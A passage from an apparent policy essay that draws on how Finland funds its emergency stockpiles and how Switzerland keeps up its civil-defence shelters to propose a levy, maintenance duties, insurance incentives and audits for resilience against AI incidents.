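The arrangement has lasted for more than 30 years, but protected funding did not guarantee working equipment. Some of the masks the agency released to hospitals in March 2020 had expired. The agency then hurriedly bought more, and tests in April showed that a shipment from China was unsuitable for hospital use. The agency's chief executive resigned within days. The expired masks suggest that the agency had paid for storage more reliably than for replacement.

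Inflation also reduces the levy's value unless parliament raises it, because the levy is a fixed amount per litre of fuel or unit of electricity. At 2% annual inflation, an unchanged levy loses a third of its buying power in 20 years. Electric cars will reduce the income from petrol too, although their owners pay the levy on electricity.

### Switzerland's shelters

Switzerland makes property owners responsible for shelters. Since the 1960s, Swiss law has aimed to provide every resident with a place in a shelter near home. Owners who build new housing must include a shelter or pay towards public ones. Since 2012, only larger new buildings in areas without enough places have normally needed their own shelter. For many years the payment was between 400 and 800 Swiss francs per place. Owners must maintain their shelters, and the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, must have them inspected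 at least once every ten years.

The country now has around nine million shelter places, roughly one for each resident. According to press accounts, building, maintaining and dismantling shelters cost about 167 million francs in 2006, or 22 francs per person, and private owners paid most of it. Upkeep alone cost less than that, but many of the ventilation systems and filters have aged since then.

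Duties on private owners also have problems. Many households use their shelter as a cellar or storeroom and would have to clear it before they could take shelter there, though this use gives them some benefit from the space during the long periods without a war. If inspections happen every ten years, a broken ventilator can go unnoticed for five years on average.

The Swiss system nearly lost its legal basis as well. On 9 March 2011 the lower house of parliament voted to abolish the duty to build shelters. Two days later an earthquake and tsunami led to the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, and in June the house reversed its vote. Abandoning an asset that the law requires takes a public decision, which is slower than cutting a budget line, and here the delay gave legislators time to change their minds. But without the accident, the duty might have ended in 2011, the same year California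 stopped maintaining its hospitals.

### What could work for AI

A levy like Finland's could pay for protection against AI incidents. A government could charge it on the electricity that data centres use, or on the revenue of large AI developers. To give a sense of scale, a 0.1% levy on the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024 would have raised about $34 million, close to what Finland collects. Investment would be a poor base for the levy, because it could collapse in a bad year while the risk from existing models remained, whereas electricity use is likely to be steadier.

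Charitable money has no such legal backing. The OpenAI Foundation can change its priorities, and most of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so a serious incident involving the company's models could shrink its funds just when they were needed. A levy on the whole industry would spread that risk, although an industry-wide slump would still reduce the money it raised.

The Swiss combination of a private duty, a payment in place of it and regular inspection could also be applied to AI risk. A law might require hospitals and water companies to keep offline backups and staff who can run essential services without AI. A small utility that couldn't maintain its own response team would pay into a regional one. Inspectors would have to watch the backup restore a system or staff run a pump by hand, because accepting a certificate that the equipment exists would repeat the mistake made with the Finnish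 masks.

Insurance could reinforce such a duty. Fan and colleagues describe schemes that charge lower premiums to countries that invest in preventing pandemics. An insurer could likewise charge a power company less if it passed a yearly test without its AI tools. This would work only if the insurer had to pay for AI incidents and could estimate how likely they were, which is hard for a new kind of risk.

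Other parts of both systems depended on a threat that changed slowly. Finnish planners can estimate how much grain and fuel the country uses from ordinary consumption figures, and a reinforced concrete wall still protects against blast after 60 years. An inspection every ten years would be useless for software that detects AI-generated images, because unmaintained software that lost 21% of its protection a year would have less than a tenth left after ten years.

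An AI fund would therefore need stable income and flexible spending. The law could fix the levy, raise it automatically with prices, reserve a share for upkeep and independent tests, and require the results to be published. The agency would choose what to buy and could drop an asset only after answering the four questions above. This would give officials more discretion than Swiss building rules do, and Finland's failed mask purchase shows that officials can misuse discretion under pressure. Outside auditors would therefore have to check the purchases as well as the accounts.

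Both countries also had a long-standing reason to pay. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War and shares a long border with Russia. Switzerland built most of its shelters during the Cold War, when many people feared a nuclear attack. Those threats were easy to explain to people paying a few extra euros for energy or a few hundred francs for a shelter place. People disagree much more about which AI incidents are likely, so an AI levy might face a repeal vote after a few quiet years. Spending part of the levy on things people would use anyway, such as faster recovery from ordinary power cuts and cyberattacks, would give them a reason to keep paying.
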